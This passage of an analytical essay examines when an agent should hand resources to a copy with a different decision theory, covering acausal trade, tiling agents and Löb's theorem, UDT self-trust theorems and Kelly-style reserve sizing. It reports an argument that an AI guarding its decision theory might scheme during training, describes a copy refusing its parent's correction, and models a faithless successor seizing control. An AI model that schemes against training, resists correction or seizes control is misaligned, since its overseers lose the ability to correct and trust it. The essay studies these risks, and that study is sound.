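| They spend $20 fighting, then split the rest | 80 | $40 | $40 |

If the original and the copy both want paperclips, neither cares which of them holds the money, and both want to avoid a fight. If each wants wealth for itself, every dollar one gains comes from the other. In that case, when the copy has taken everything, the original would rather fight and end up with $40 than accept nothing, even though the fight destroys a fifth of the money.

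If a parent wants wealth for itself and continues to exist after the handover, it loses its money by handing it to a copy that also wants wealth for itself. The copy does exactly what the parent would do in its place, so it isn't malfunctioning. The parent could avoid the problem by naming the original in the goal, so that the copy wants money in the original's account. It could also switch itself off at the handover, if it regards the remaining copy as itself.

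The parent can also prevent the fight by changing its goal before the copying. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to find itself as either of the two agents. Any division of the $100 is then worth 0.5 × $100 = $50 to it on average, while the fight is worth $40. It can secure the $50 by adopting as its goal a weighted sum of both agents' wealth, with each weight equal to its probability of being that agent. If extra money is worth less to it the more it has, it will also care how the money is divided. With utility equal to the square root of wealth, an even split gives a utility of about 7.1, while a half chance of getting everything gives an expected utility of 5. After the copying, each agent knows which one it is, and an agent that would do better by taking everything no longer has a selfish reason to adopt the new goal.

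Not every agent could do this. Some can rewrite themselves only with an outside device, which they may reach after learning which copy they are. Some don't know that copies of them exist. Others would need a different architecture to hold a different goal. A parent that plans a handover at least knows that a copy will be made. But if it is sure that it will remain the original, the new goal gives all the weight to the parent's own wealth and is therefore the same as the old one.

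### Identical goals without approval

A parent and a copy with impartial goals have no reason to disagree over who holds the money, but the parent can still disapprove of how the copy spends it. Oesterheld describes an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can either reduce suffering a little further, which is worth 1 to everyone who shares its goal, or create something worth 100 to agents in distant parts of the universe who also care about art or discovery. The agent and these distant agents can't affect one another's choices. But some of them face the reverse choice, with suffering they could easily relieve, and they may think about it in much the same way. The agent's generosity would then be evidence that they will be generous too.

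This kind of exchange is called acausal trade because each side's giving is evidence that the other gives, but doesn't cause it to. Suppose a parent that wants paperclips anywhere in the universe gives 100 units of resources to a copy that has the same goal but uses evidential decision theory. The copy can use everything for paperclips, or it can use 30 units for something that distant agents want. It expects that if it gives the 30 units, the distant agents' matching choices will produce as many extra paperclips as 60 units would. If it keeps everything, it expects them to make none for it. Let D be the value of what the distant agents actually contribute.

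| Who is calculating | Copy gives 30 | Copy keeps everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidential copy | 70 + 60 = 130 | 100 | +30 |
| A causal parent | 70 + D | 100 + D | −30 |

The causal parent treats D as fixed, so it counts the 30 units as wasted. It can agree with the copy about every fact, including how closely the distant agents' choices match the copy's. Both want paperclips, and neither has made an arithmetic error. Conversely, an evidential parent would object that a causal copy would keep its 100 units and pass up an expected 130.

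Even if the correlation is imperfect, the copy's own theory favors giving as long as giving raises the probability of the matching choices by more than 0.5, since the copy gives up 30 and half of 60 is 30. If the correlation is weaker, the copy keeps its resources, and the causal parent has no reason to object.

A causal parent that could build any successor would avoid the loss by building Son-of-CDT, which doesn't give to agents whom its own creation can't affect. If it can only build a plain evidential copy, the copy will gain from nearby predictors who examine it but will also make the distant trade. If the parent expects those gains to be worth 50 units, it should still hand over control, because by its own calculation it loses 30 to the distant trade and comes out 20 ahead. If it expects them to be worth 20, it should keep control. The parent could also make the copy care only about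 nearby paperclips, so that distant agents had nothing to offer it. But a parent that wants paperclips everywhere would be changing the copy's goals to correct for the copy's decision theory.

The copy's goals might seem to an observer to have changed even if they haven't. Oesterheld argues that agents who trade with distant agents whose choices correlate with their own should each act, in their own part of the universe, as if they wanted a weighted sum of what all the participants want. A paperclip maker that followed this advice might start paying for art because other participants value it. One could test whether it had come to value art for its own sake by convincing it that no distant agents' choices correlated with its own. If it still wanted only paperclips, it would stop paying for art.

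The test relies on the copy having fairly simple goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* points out that, in its standard model, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives maximum utility whenever the agent follows that policy. An observer could therefore describe a copy that takes one box as an agent that uses causal decision theory and strongly prefers to leave box A behind. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, though it is a clumsy explanation if the copy leaves box A behind only when a predictor is involved.

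### Agents that protect their decision theory

An agent may have reason to protect its decision theory as well as its goals, because a successor with the right goals and the wrong decision theory can waste the agent's resources. *decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming* applies this to AI systems in training. The usual argument for expecting an AI to scheme, or pretend to go along with its training while pursuing other aims, is that it has a long-term goal and knows that training would alter that goal. The essay makes a similar argument about decision theories. If an AI expects training to make it reason in a way that it thinks would serve its goal less well, it has a reason to resist. According to the essay, an AI with the values people wanted could still waste a large fraction of their resources by making acausal deals they think pointless or refusing deals they think important.

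According to a reply to the essay, causal agents very often want to become more like evidential ones. This is compatible with the essay's argument, which applies only to changes that the agent expects would make it less effective. A causal agent may welcome Son-of-CDT as a successor but resist one that takes all correlations into account.

The copy will apply the same reasoning after the handover. In the example, if the parent later asked the evidential copy to adopt plain CDT, the copy would expect to lose the 30-unit gain from distant trade. That would give it a reason to refuse, for the sake of the paperclips they both want. The parent may therefore find it harder to undo a mistaken choice of decision theory because the copy shares its goals.

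### Whether decision theories resemble values or beliefs

How much a parent should worry about a copy's different decision theory depends on whether the disagreement would last. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether sufficiently intelligent agents would arrive at the same decision theory. If they would, the difference between a parent and its copy is temporary, like a disagreement between two people when only one has heard the evidence. If not, handing decisions to the copy is more like handing them to someone with slightly different values.

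People who compare decision theories to values see no reason to expect agents to converge on one theory. They point out that a causal agent and an evidential agent, if free to rewrite themselves, become agents with different decision theories. Each resulting agent is content with its own way of choosing, so more intelligence would help it apply its theory better but give it no reason to switch.

Their opponents doubt this because they are sure that greater intelligence leads agents to cooperate with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first side replies that Son-of-CDT still doesn't help a twin that is too far away for any signal to reach.

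The defenders of convergence concede this, but say that beliefs don't always converge either. Suppose two people are unsure whether a coin is fair or has heads on both sides. One starts out 10% confident that it is two-headed, and the other 90%. After ten heads in a row, they are about 99.1% and 99.99% confident. A third person who starts at zero stays at zero however many heads come up. So beliefs converge within classes of starting points. Decision theories might do the same, and all the minds that anyone builds might fall into a single class. The participant who suggested this wasn't confident of it and said that nobody had studied the matter.

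The comparison with the coin is weaker than it looks because the people who began at 10% and 90% disagreed about a fact, and the tosses gave them evidence about it. The causal parent and its evidential copy can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether to give away the 30 units. Learning more about the distant agents would not settle that disagreement. Comparing how much an agent earns by following each theory would not settle it either, since the theories differ on which earnings count in favour of a choice.

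Philosophical argument might still lead the parent and the copy to agree. Human decision theorists change their minds after thinking about cases, and few do so by calculating which theory would have the best effects if they believed it. An agent could revise its decision theory in the same way if it treated the theory as an opinion about how to choose, but not if it used the theory to judge every proposed change to itself, including changes to the theory. Whether two agents converge may therefore depend on their design as well as their intelligence. Even if they would eventually converge, the parent has to decide on the handover before then, and the copy may spend the resources before either has finished thinking.

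Those who expect decision theories to converge also question the idea that values are simply given. A human, and probably an AI, starts with only a partial representation of what it wants. Turning this into a full ranking of outcomes takes a lot of reasoning, which depends on principles about evidence and choice. On this view, convergence in decision theory would tend to bring values together too. But if decision theories don't converge, this dependence is a problem for a handover. A copy could start with exactly the parent's half-formed values, reflect on them using its different principles, and end up wanting something else, even though no one had altered its goals. The risk is lower for a parent whose goal is already as definite as "more paperclips" than for one that wants to do good and is unsure what that involves.

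One proposal is to build agents that try to avoid acts relying on a decision theory their builders might reject on reflection, and that help the builders work out which theory they accept. In the example, the copy would leave the 30 units unspent until the parent had made up its mind about distant trade. The person who proposed this approach had no view on whether it was more promising for decision theories than for values. The approach protects the parent best when waiting does little harm. It is harder to apply when a predictor examined the parent long ago, because a copy facing the predictor's boxes must take either one or both, and each choice relies on a theory the parent might later reject.

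## What could justify trust in a successor whose choices cannot be foreseen

In most of the cases so far, the parent could work out what each possible successor would do, because the problem was small and the successor's rule was simple. A successor that runs most of the parent's affairs will be much harder to predict. If the parent could calculate every choice in advance, it could make those choices itself and would gain nothing from the successor except a way of binding itself.

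The parent must therefore judge the successor by its general properties, such as what it wants and how it chooses. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) made this a requirement for theories of self-modifying agents and called it the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Similarly, a programmer whose chess program plays better than she does can't predict its next move, but she expects it to win because she knows it searches for winning moves.

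Work on tiling has mostly dealt with the easiest case, in which parent and successor have the same goals and reason in the same way. Even in this case, researchers have found it hard to say what would justify the parent's confidence in its successor.

### Why an agent that relies on proofs can't approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents act only on proofs. Let T be a system of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. The parent takes an act only if it can prove in T that the act is safe, meaning that the act either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. The parent now wants to build a copy that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. It would like to reason as follows:

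1. The copy will take an act only if it has found a proof in T that the act is safe.
2. If T proves that an act is safe, then the act is safe.
3. So whatever the copy does will be safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the copy's program, without knowing which acts the copy will take. It also has to prove step 2 in T, and Löb's theorem prevents this, even though the parent relies on T for all its own acts. According to the theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T can also prove S. To prove step 2 for every act the copy might take, T would have to prove that every act is safe, including melting down all the paperclips the parent ever made.

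The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be "melting down all the paperclips is safe", and suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S", which T can express because statements about proofs can be coded as statements about numbers. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. Combining this with L gives a proof of S. So if T proves L, T proves S.
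2. By the starting assumption, if T proves S, then S. So if T proves L, then S.
3. The last sentence is L itself, and every step so far can take place inside T. So T proves L.
4. From L, and the fact that T proves L, it follows that S.

T therefore proves that melting down the paperclips is safe. The same argument works for any sentence S. If S is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then "if T proves S, then S" means that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

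LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains trust between agents of this kind as the ability to prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true. The parent can't prove this even about an exact copy with no faults, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle. Anyone who accepts proofs in T, including the parent, can check each of the copy's proofs and agree with it. But the parent would then have to supervise every act, so it would gain little by handing over decisions.

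### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The parent could use a stronger system than its copy. If it adds to T an axiom that proofs in T are reliable, it can approve a copy that uses plain T. But that copy can approve only successors that use a system weaker than T. A parent that starts ten levels up runs out of levels after ten generations. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help much, because the first successor must be at a finite one.

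Each generation would also be worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that keeps growing new ones. For any particular starting height, ordinary arithmetic can prove that every way of playing eventually wins, but it can't prove the general statement about all heights. An agent with the extra axiom that proofs in arithmetic are reliable can combine the separate results to prove the general statement, but a copy without that axiom could not.

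An agent could also avoid the obstacle by using separate rules for changing itself and for acting on the outside world. Before changing itself, it would have to prove only that it would still follow its rules afterwards. This doesn't help a parent that builds a copy, since the copy is part of the outside world. It's also a weak safeguard, because an agent forbidden to make some change to its own program could build a machine to make the change.

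Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways round the obstacle. One uses an infinite sequence of systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on, each with an axiom that proofs in the next are reliable. This simple version fails because raising every index by one turns any proof in T0 into a proof in T1. T0 could therefore prove that its own proofs are reliable, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove everything.

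The repair makes each axiom conditional, so that Tn allows reliance on proofs in the next system only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger theory, such as standard set theory. T0 can prove that this condition holds for any particular number, but not that it holds for all numbers, which blocks the trick of raising every index. Agents can then keep approving successors forever, and all of them accept proofs in the original T. However, T0 can still prove that it would be inconsistent if no number encoded such a proof, so it proves that some number does. An agent that reasons in T0 must therefore reach the absurd conclusion that set theory is contradictory.

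The other method, parametric polymorphism, adds a number k of unspecified size to T. If k is above zero and a statement can be proved in the system, the agent may accept that statement with k − 1 in place of k. When the copy proves that an act is safe for k steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for k − 1 steps. From outside the system, k can be chosen to be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors can be arbitrarily long. But it is unclear what k would mean to the agent, or what a rational agent would have to believe about the world to accept these axioms.

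*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposed a different repair in the same year. It adds a notion of "assertible" to arithmetic and drops the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not. A sound system of this kind can in effect verify its own soundness.

A parent that got round the obstacle would still have trouble trusting a copy that learns, because the copy's sensors will detect things the parent hasn't seen. The parent could check that the copy would be safe under every combination of readings, but ten yes-or-no sensors give 1,024 combinations, and each extra sensor doubles the number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid checking every combination by letting the parent prove that the copy believes only true readings. That takes the full strength of set theory, and again the parent must use a stronger theory than the copy. They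 expect that the method with k would solve this too, but they haven't written out a proof.

Uncertainty adds a further difficulty, because new information can turn a good bet into a bad one, though it can't invalidate a proof. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average. A bet that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails is worth $30, so the agent accepts. If it had known that the coin had landed tails, it would have valued the bet at $10 and refused. The parent therefore can't infer that a bet is good just because the copy's estimate was favourable, since the copy may have missed something. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version, the copy must observe every uncertain quantity before it acts.

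An agent that only has to reach a threshold can also be very wasteful. Suppose the threshold is an expected utility of 2 × 10^15, and the agent finds an act that would certainly bring 10^16. It might take that act with probability 0.3, do nothing with probability 0.6, and destroy 10^16 with probability 0.1. Its expected utility would be 0.3 × 10^16 − 0.1 × 10^16, which equals the threshold. A parent could prove that its copy would always meet the threshold and still lose most of the utility it could have had. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their abstract that their methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzles.

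### Trust as having no wish to interfere

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any agent would tile. Demski and colleagues took up the idea with agents that maximise expected utility, and offered what they call mathematical sketches of a theory.

Under another definition, a parent trusts a successor if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the successor. Trust in this sense always depends on which modifications are possible. A parent might trust a successor when it can change only the successor's reply to one question, but not when it can rewrite the whole program. A set of an agent's properties "tiles" if the agent trusts its later self when the available modifications include some that would destroy those properties. A safeguard is unlikely to tile by itself, because whether an agent wants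 to keep it depends on how the rest of the agent works.

This kind of trust is weaker than the everyday kind. A parent that expects its successor to do badly still trusts the successor in this sense if the parent can't think of a change that would help.

To state their theorems, Demski and colleagues need to compare an agent that rewrites itself with one that behaves the same way without doing so. They pair each self-modifying act with a lookalike that leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might modify itself with a soldering iron, or only pretend to, and an observer couldn't tell the difference. To find a policy's effective policy, they replace each self-modifying act with its lookalike and change the policy so that it gives the responses the modification would have forced. They repeat this until no self-modifications remain.

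Suppose a robot plans to solder its circuits on Monday so that it will refuse a blackmailer on Tuesday. Without the soldering, it would pay.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with self-modification | solder in a refusal | pay (but the soldering overrides this) |
| Its effective policy | pretend to solder | refuse |

The first theorem is about the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, often called UDT 1.1. It picks the policy π that maximises E_p[U | π], where E_p is the expectation on the agent's prior. The theorem needs a single assumption, called Policy Fairness, which is that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. In symbols, writing eff(π) for the effective policy of π:

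if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p[U | π₁] = E_p[U | π₂]

The theorem is that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. To prove it, take any such policy and call it π_m. Its effective policy contains no self-modifications, so finding the effective policy of eff(π_m) changes nothing:

eff(eff(π_m)) = eff(π_m)

This means that π_m and eff(π_m) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility:

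E_p[U | π_m] = E_p[U | eff(π_m)]

But eff(π_m) is a policy the agent could choose. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good policy that doesn't, and the agent has no reason to modify itself.

Some assumption of fairness is unavoidable, because an environment could punish every agent that did not modify itself. But Policy Fairness excludes some situations that matter for a handover, such as those where other parties offer worse terms to agents that have rewritten themselves to bargain better.

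The proof also works for any prior, however unreasonable, so an updateless agent's self-trust, in this sense, is no evidence that it will do well.

Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the theorem because UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so the agent never has to rely on a choice it can't foresee. With two possible acts and 100 possible observations, it would have to compare 2^100 policies, or about 10^30. Any real agent has to leave some of its thinking until a situation comes up, and the Vingean principle is about trusting the agent that will do that thinking.

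### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, is closer to what the principle requires. It chooses its response to one observation at a time, while uncertain how it would respond to others. That uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself, as in Dai's problem with the green and red buttons, where it can get stuck pressing red.

We can exclude such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each response in it is also at least as good when the agent considers that response alone. The button case violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green once looks worse.

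If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. If it did, its actual policy would include that act. The effective policy, which replaces the act with its harmless lookalike, would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the lookalike would then be at least as good as the act, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too, because the agent trusts itself only by assuming, without justification, that its own decisions are good.

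Their main theorem replaces that assumption with several that describe how the agent reasons about itself. It applies only to limited modifications, each of which changes a single response and can't force any further modification. Suppose the robot can solder in a definite reply on Monday, or leave Tuesday's reply until Tuesday. The proof goes through the following steps:

1. Soldering in a reply is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot would make that reply anyway. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
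2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday act that modifies nothing and a reply on Tuesday.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well as this best combination if Tuesday's reply is whatever reply belongs to it, even though the robot doesn't know which reply that is. This is Faith in Joint Argmax. (The argmax is the option that scores highest.)
4. The robot is certain that the reply in the best combination is also the one that scores highest by itself. This is Action Coordination.
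5. The robot is certain that on Tuesday it will choose the reply that scores highest by itself. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

So soldering is worth no more than the best Monday act that leaves Tuesday's reply open. The robot relies only on knowing the rule it will use on Tuesday, and doesn't need to know what it will say. This is the sort of trust the Vingean principle requires.

Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption because it requires the robot to value a choice it hasn't yet worked out as highly as if it had. Suppose that, on Monday's estimates, reply X is worth 60 and reply Y is worth 50. A perfect reasoner knows that its rule will pick X. A robot with limited computing time may be only 80% sure that its calculation will favour X, and may learn nothing about the replies' value from the result. It then values the unknown reply at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. The assumption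 fails, because the robot would gain 2 by soldering in X. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

They also prove a variant with a simpler form of faith that concerns one choice at a time. This variant requires Naive Action Coordination, the assumption that learning how the agent responds to one observation never changes which response to another observation is best.

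| Decision rule | What the theorem assumes | Modifications covered |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Policy Fairness | any that force definite responses |
| UDT 1.0 | Policy Fairness, Policy Coordination | any that force definite responses |
| UDT 1.0 | Fine-Grained Fairness, Faith in Joint Argmax, Action Coordination, Knowledge of Decision Procedure | one response at a time |
| UDT 1.0 | Fine-Grained Fairness, Faith in Argmax, Naive Action Coordination, Knowledge of Decision Procedure | one response at a time |

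All four results also assume that a modification is certain to work. The two in the lower rows require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to contradictions like those in the logical approach. Paul Christiano and others have devised a way for probabilities to refer to themselves consistently, but no real computer could carry it out.

### Allowing for errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. The document is unsigned and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be later than that. It shows no sign of peer review, so its proofs warrant caution.

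It lets the agent undervalue the unknown choice by up to ε. It then argues that no self-modification can look more than ε better than leaving things alone, because the proof uses the assumption only once and the other steps don't magnify the error. In the robot's case, ε is 2, exactly what the robot would gain by soldering in X.

The document then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, using a theory of bounded rationality that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. Under further conditions, the agent's average error tends to zero, and so does the average advantage of modifying itself. The agent may still make serious mistakes, as long as they become rare. This result does little to reassure a parent that hands over most of its resources once, because a serious mistake in the first week could leave it with nothing.

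One of the further conditions is that the agent's response in one situation carries no information about its response in another. The document shows with an example why its argument needs this. An agent chooses between A and B in one situation and between P and Q in another, with these payoffs:

| | P in the other situation | Q in the other situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

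A is better by 0.1 whatever happens in the other situation. But suppose the agent always chooses Q there if it chooses A here, and P if it chooses B. Then A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with A corresponding to taking both boxes. The condition therefore excludes correlations much like those that make a parent want a different decision theory.

The document offers two ways to do without the condition. The agent can restrict itself to cases in which its chosen response would be best whatever it did elsewhere, though these may not include the best outcome available. Or it can commit to trying every combination of responses repeatedly, in an ever smaller share of rounds, which is impossible if it makes the decision only once.

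### What a theorem about a different decision theory would need

In each of these theorems, the parent has no reason to change its own decision rule, and the later agent it trusts has the same utility function, prior and decision rule. Demski and colleagues say that the idea of trust also applies between separate agents, including people and AI systems, but they prove no theorem about a parent and a copy with different decision theories.

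Their proof doesn't carry over to such a copy. The causal parent wants paperclips, but its evidential copy gives 30 of its 100 units to distant agents. The parent knows the copy's calculation will favour this, and by the parent's own formula the choice is 30 units worse than the best one. The robot that undervalued Tuesday's reply by 2 could correct its error by finishing its calculation, but further calculation would not change the parent's estimate of the 30-unit loss, because its formula and the copy's score the same act differently.

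A causal parent should find son-of-CDT easier to trust, because it maximises the parent's own formula as it stood at the handover. A parent confident that its successor would calculate well might be able to justify something like Faith in Joint Argmax. But the existing theorems wouldn't establish this either, because Demski and colleagues deliberately leave causal notions out of their framework.

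A theorem that justified handing over to a copy with a different rule would have to do several things that these don't:

- It would have to compare handing over with keeping control, using the parent's own theory. A parent might see no way to improve the copy's individual responses and still do better to keep its resources.
- It would have to limit how much the parent could lose, by its own reckoning, through the copy's use of a different rule. The parent needn't foresee any particular choice for this. It would be enough to show that distant trade would never cost more than nearby predictors would bring in.
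- It would have to allow for other parties that know who built the copy. In place of Policy Fairness, it might assume some limit on how much worse their terms could be.
- It would have to cover a change to the whole decision rule, including the way the copy will build its own successors, and show that the parent's goals survive all this. The theorems that come closest to the Vingean principle cover changes to one response.
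- It would have to handle two sets of probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves this as an open question, because its proof relies on the successor's using the same system of probabilities as the agent that approves it.

The last requirement is difficult to meet even for a single agent that keeps thinking. Its beliefs change without new observations, so its policy has to specify what it will do in each possible state of belief. In logical induction, the method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, a full description of a later state of belief is longer than any statement the agent has yet given a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed addressing this by requiring that today's probability for a statement equal the average of the probabilities the agent might give it tomorrow. But an agent could meet that requirement by being certain that its probabilities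 will never change, so Demski and colleagues think further constraints are needed. They conjecture that a tiling theorem for agents with limited computing power is possible with these constraints.

If no theorem shows that a copy deserves trust, the parent might hope to learn from experience whether it does. Demski and colleagues doubt that an agent can learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. A parent that watches a copy for a year can learn how the copy handles that year's problems, but not how it would have responded to a blackmail threat that nobody made, or what it will do once the parent can no longer take back the resources it handed over.

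## How much to hand over when trust is incomplete

A parent that can neither prove its copy trustworthy nor watch it for long enough has to act on an estimate of how trustworthy it is. Under the argument for handing over, the parent should give up most of its resources but keep a reserve, which might let it recover if the copy turned out badly. But a good copy could have put that reserve to better use.

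### How large a share to give

To illustrate, suppose a parent gives a share s of its resources to a copy. The copy is faithful with probability q, in which case it multiplies what it receives by m > 1. Otherwise the parent loses that share. The resources the parent keeps hold their value.

If the parent starts with 1, it ends with 1 − s + ms when the copy is faithful and 1 − s when it isn't. The average is

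q(1 − s + ms) + (1 − q)(1 − s) = 1 + (qm − 1)s

If value is linear in resources, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, the parent cares only about this average. The average rises with s whenever qm is above 1, so the parent then hands over everything. A parent that wants as many paperclips as possible would do this, even though at q = 0.9 it has a 10% chance of ending with none.

Now suppose value is logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same. The parent maximises

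q × ln(1 + (m − 1)s) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − s)

At the best share, a slightly larger gift would add exactly as much expected value through the faithful copy as it would take away through the faithless one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(m − 1) / (1 + (m − 1)s) = (1 − q) / (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (qm − 1) / (m − 1)

If qm is 1 or less, the parent keeps everything. This rule is the Kelly criterion, which gamblers use to decide how much of their money to stake on a favourable bet. For q = 0.9 and m = 2, the best share to hand over is 80%. The table shows the results for a parent that starts with 100 units. The last column gives the certain amount that a parent with logarithmic utility would find equally good.

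| Share handed over | Units if faithful | Units if faithless | Average | Equally good certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 140 | 134 |
| 80% | 180 | 20 | 164 | 144 |
| 95% | 195 | 5 | 176 | 135 |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The best share for a logarithmic parent to hand over is always below q, however large m is. It is more than half only if m is above 1/(2q − 1), which is 1.25 when q is 0.9 and 5 when q is 0.6. If the parent thinks the copy is at most 50% likely to be faithful, the best share is never more than half.

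A parent with no sensible value for q could try to limit its regret, which is how much less it ends up with than if it had known whether the copy was faithful. The regret is (m − 1)(1 − s) with a faithful copy and s with a faithless one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at s = (m − 1)/m. For m = 2, the parent hands over half.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to how much freedom to allow a biased delegate. In one example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the delegate knows. The delegate always wants a number 1/2 higher than the right one, and the loss is the square of the error. With a fixed rule, the lowest worst-case loss the person in charge can achieve is 1/4, either by choosing 1/2 herself or by letting the delegate choose any number from 0 to 1. She does better by picking the rule at random: if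 she sets the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the delegate choose any number from 1/2 to 1, her expected loss is never above 3/16.

The best rule always allows one low default action, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range with randomly chosen limits. This lowers the worst-case expected loss to about 0.166. The delegate in this model has the same bias everywhere, but a copy with another decision theory agrees with its parent about most problems and disagrees sharply about a few. The parent may therefore do better by restricting which problems the copy handles.

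### When a reserve protects nothing

The model assumes that a faithless copy can waste only what the parent gave it. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) separates handing over decisions from handing over trust, which people do when they put AI systems in a position to ruin them if the systems chose to. A parent can put a copy in that position even while keeping a large reserve. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* makes a similar point about a limited agent that designs a stronger one. The limited agent starts out in control but finds it hard to stay in control.

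Suppose a faithless copy could seize everything once it held more than 60 of the parent's 100 units. With q = 0.9 and m = 2 again, a parent with logarithmic values would hand over 60, because handing over more would carry a 10% chance of ending with nothing. A parent with linear values would hand over all 100. Neither parent has a reason to hand over 80, since the 20 units the parent kept would earn nothing if the copy were faithful and would be lost if it were faithless.

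The share of resources can also be a poor measure of control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Kokotajlo compares the most extreme handovers to a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. Similarly, a parent that kept 40% of its resources but spent them as the copy advised would have very little control.

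Dividing the resources among several copies helps only if they would fail independently. If two copies each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is 1%, but it may still be close to 10% if they run the same program. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubts that "trust" is the right word for risks spread over many agents. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but people wouldn't normally say that the shareholders had handed over trust. The commenter would ask instead how much oversight there is and how concentrated power is in one AI system.

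Kokotajlo thinks people should normally hand over trust only to AI systems that deserve it, but he allows that the alternatives may be worse, for example in an arms race close to war. In the model, whatever the parent keeps is safe, so such cases are left out.

### What happens to the reserve

If the parent runs its reserve on its old decision theory, the reserve keeps that theory's weaknesses. Suppose each unit that the parent keeps shrinks to k units, where k is below 1, because of bad bargains and successful threats. A parent with linear values then hands over everything if qm is above k, even if it expects the handover to shrink its resources. For a logarithmic parent, the best share becomes

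s = (qm − k) / (m − k)

With q = 0.9 and m = 2, the share rises from 80% to 83% if k is 0.8, and to 87% if k is 0.5. It stays below q because even a poor reserve is much better than none when the copy is faithless.

Keeping a reserve can also expose the copy's share to blackmail. If a causal parent builds a successor that refuses to pay, but keeps $100 million in reserve, the blackmailer with the market-crashing virus can demand that money from the parent instead. The parent wants paperclips, and a crash would cost its successor money that would have gone to making them, so the parent pays. The parent could prevent this by keeping too little to be worth demanding, or by locking the reserve into a use that no threat can change, though that would also make the reserve less useful in an emergency.

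### Keeping the power to take resources back

A parent might prefer to hand over a large share and keep the right to reclaim it. Suppose that, if the copy is faithless, the parent has an even chance of finding out in time to recover the whole share. With q = 0.9 and m = 2, the best share for a logarithmic parent rises from 80% to 89%, and the handover is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 159 units, compared with 144 if the handover is permanent.

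This assumes that m stays the same, but the power to take back control can destroy the commitment that made the copy useful. In Parfit's desert case, suppose the stranded agent's parent uses causal decision theory and could take back control once the agent was in town. The parent would do so to keep the $1,000 that the agent had promised the driver. The driver would foresee this and leave the agent in the desert.

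*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) defines the credibility of a contract as the probability that the person offering it will honour it, given what the other party believes. If the trip costs the driver $200, she should offer the lift only if the promise has a credibility above 20%. A blackmailer who releases her virus only when she is quite sure of payment is easier to deter, because even a modest chance that the copy will stay in charge and refuse is enough to stop her.

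If being able to reverse the handover lowered m from 2 to 1.2, the parent with logarithmic utility would hand over only 68%, and the arrangement would be worth the same to it as 106 units for certain. The parent should therefore make the handover permanent unless a reversible one keeps m above about 1.8.

Delaying recall might preserve some of both benefits. The virus lies dormant for only a day, so a parent that must give a week's notice can't take over in time to pay. But a faithless copy could use that week to move the resources out of reach. The parent could instead limit recall to cases where the copy's goals have changed, but others would have to trust the parent not to claim such a change whenever keeping a promise went against its interests.

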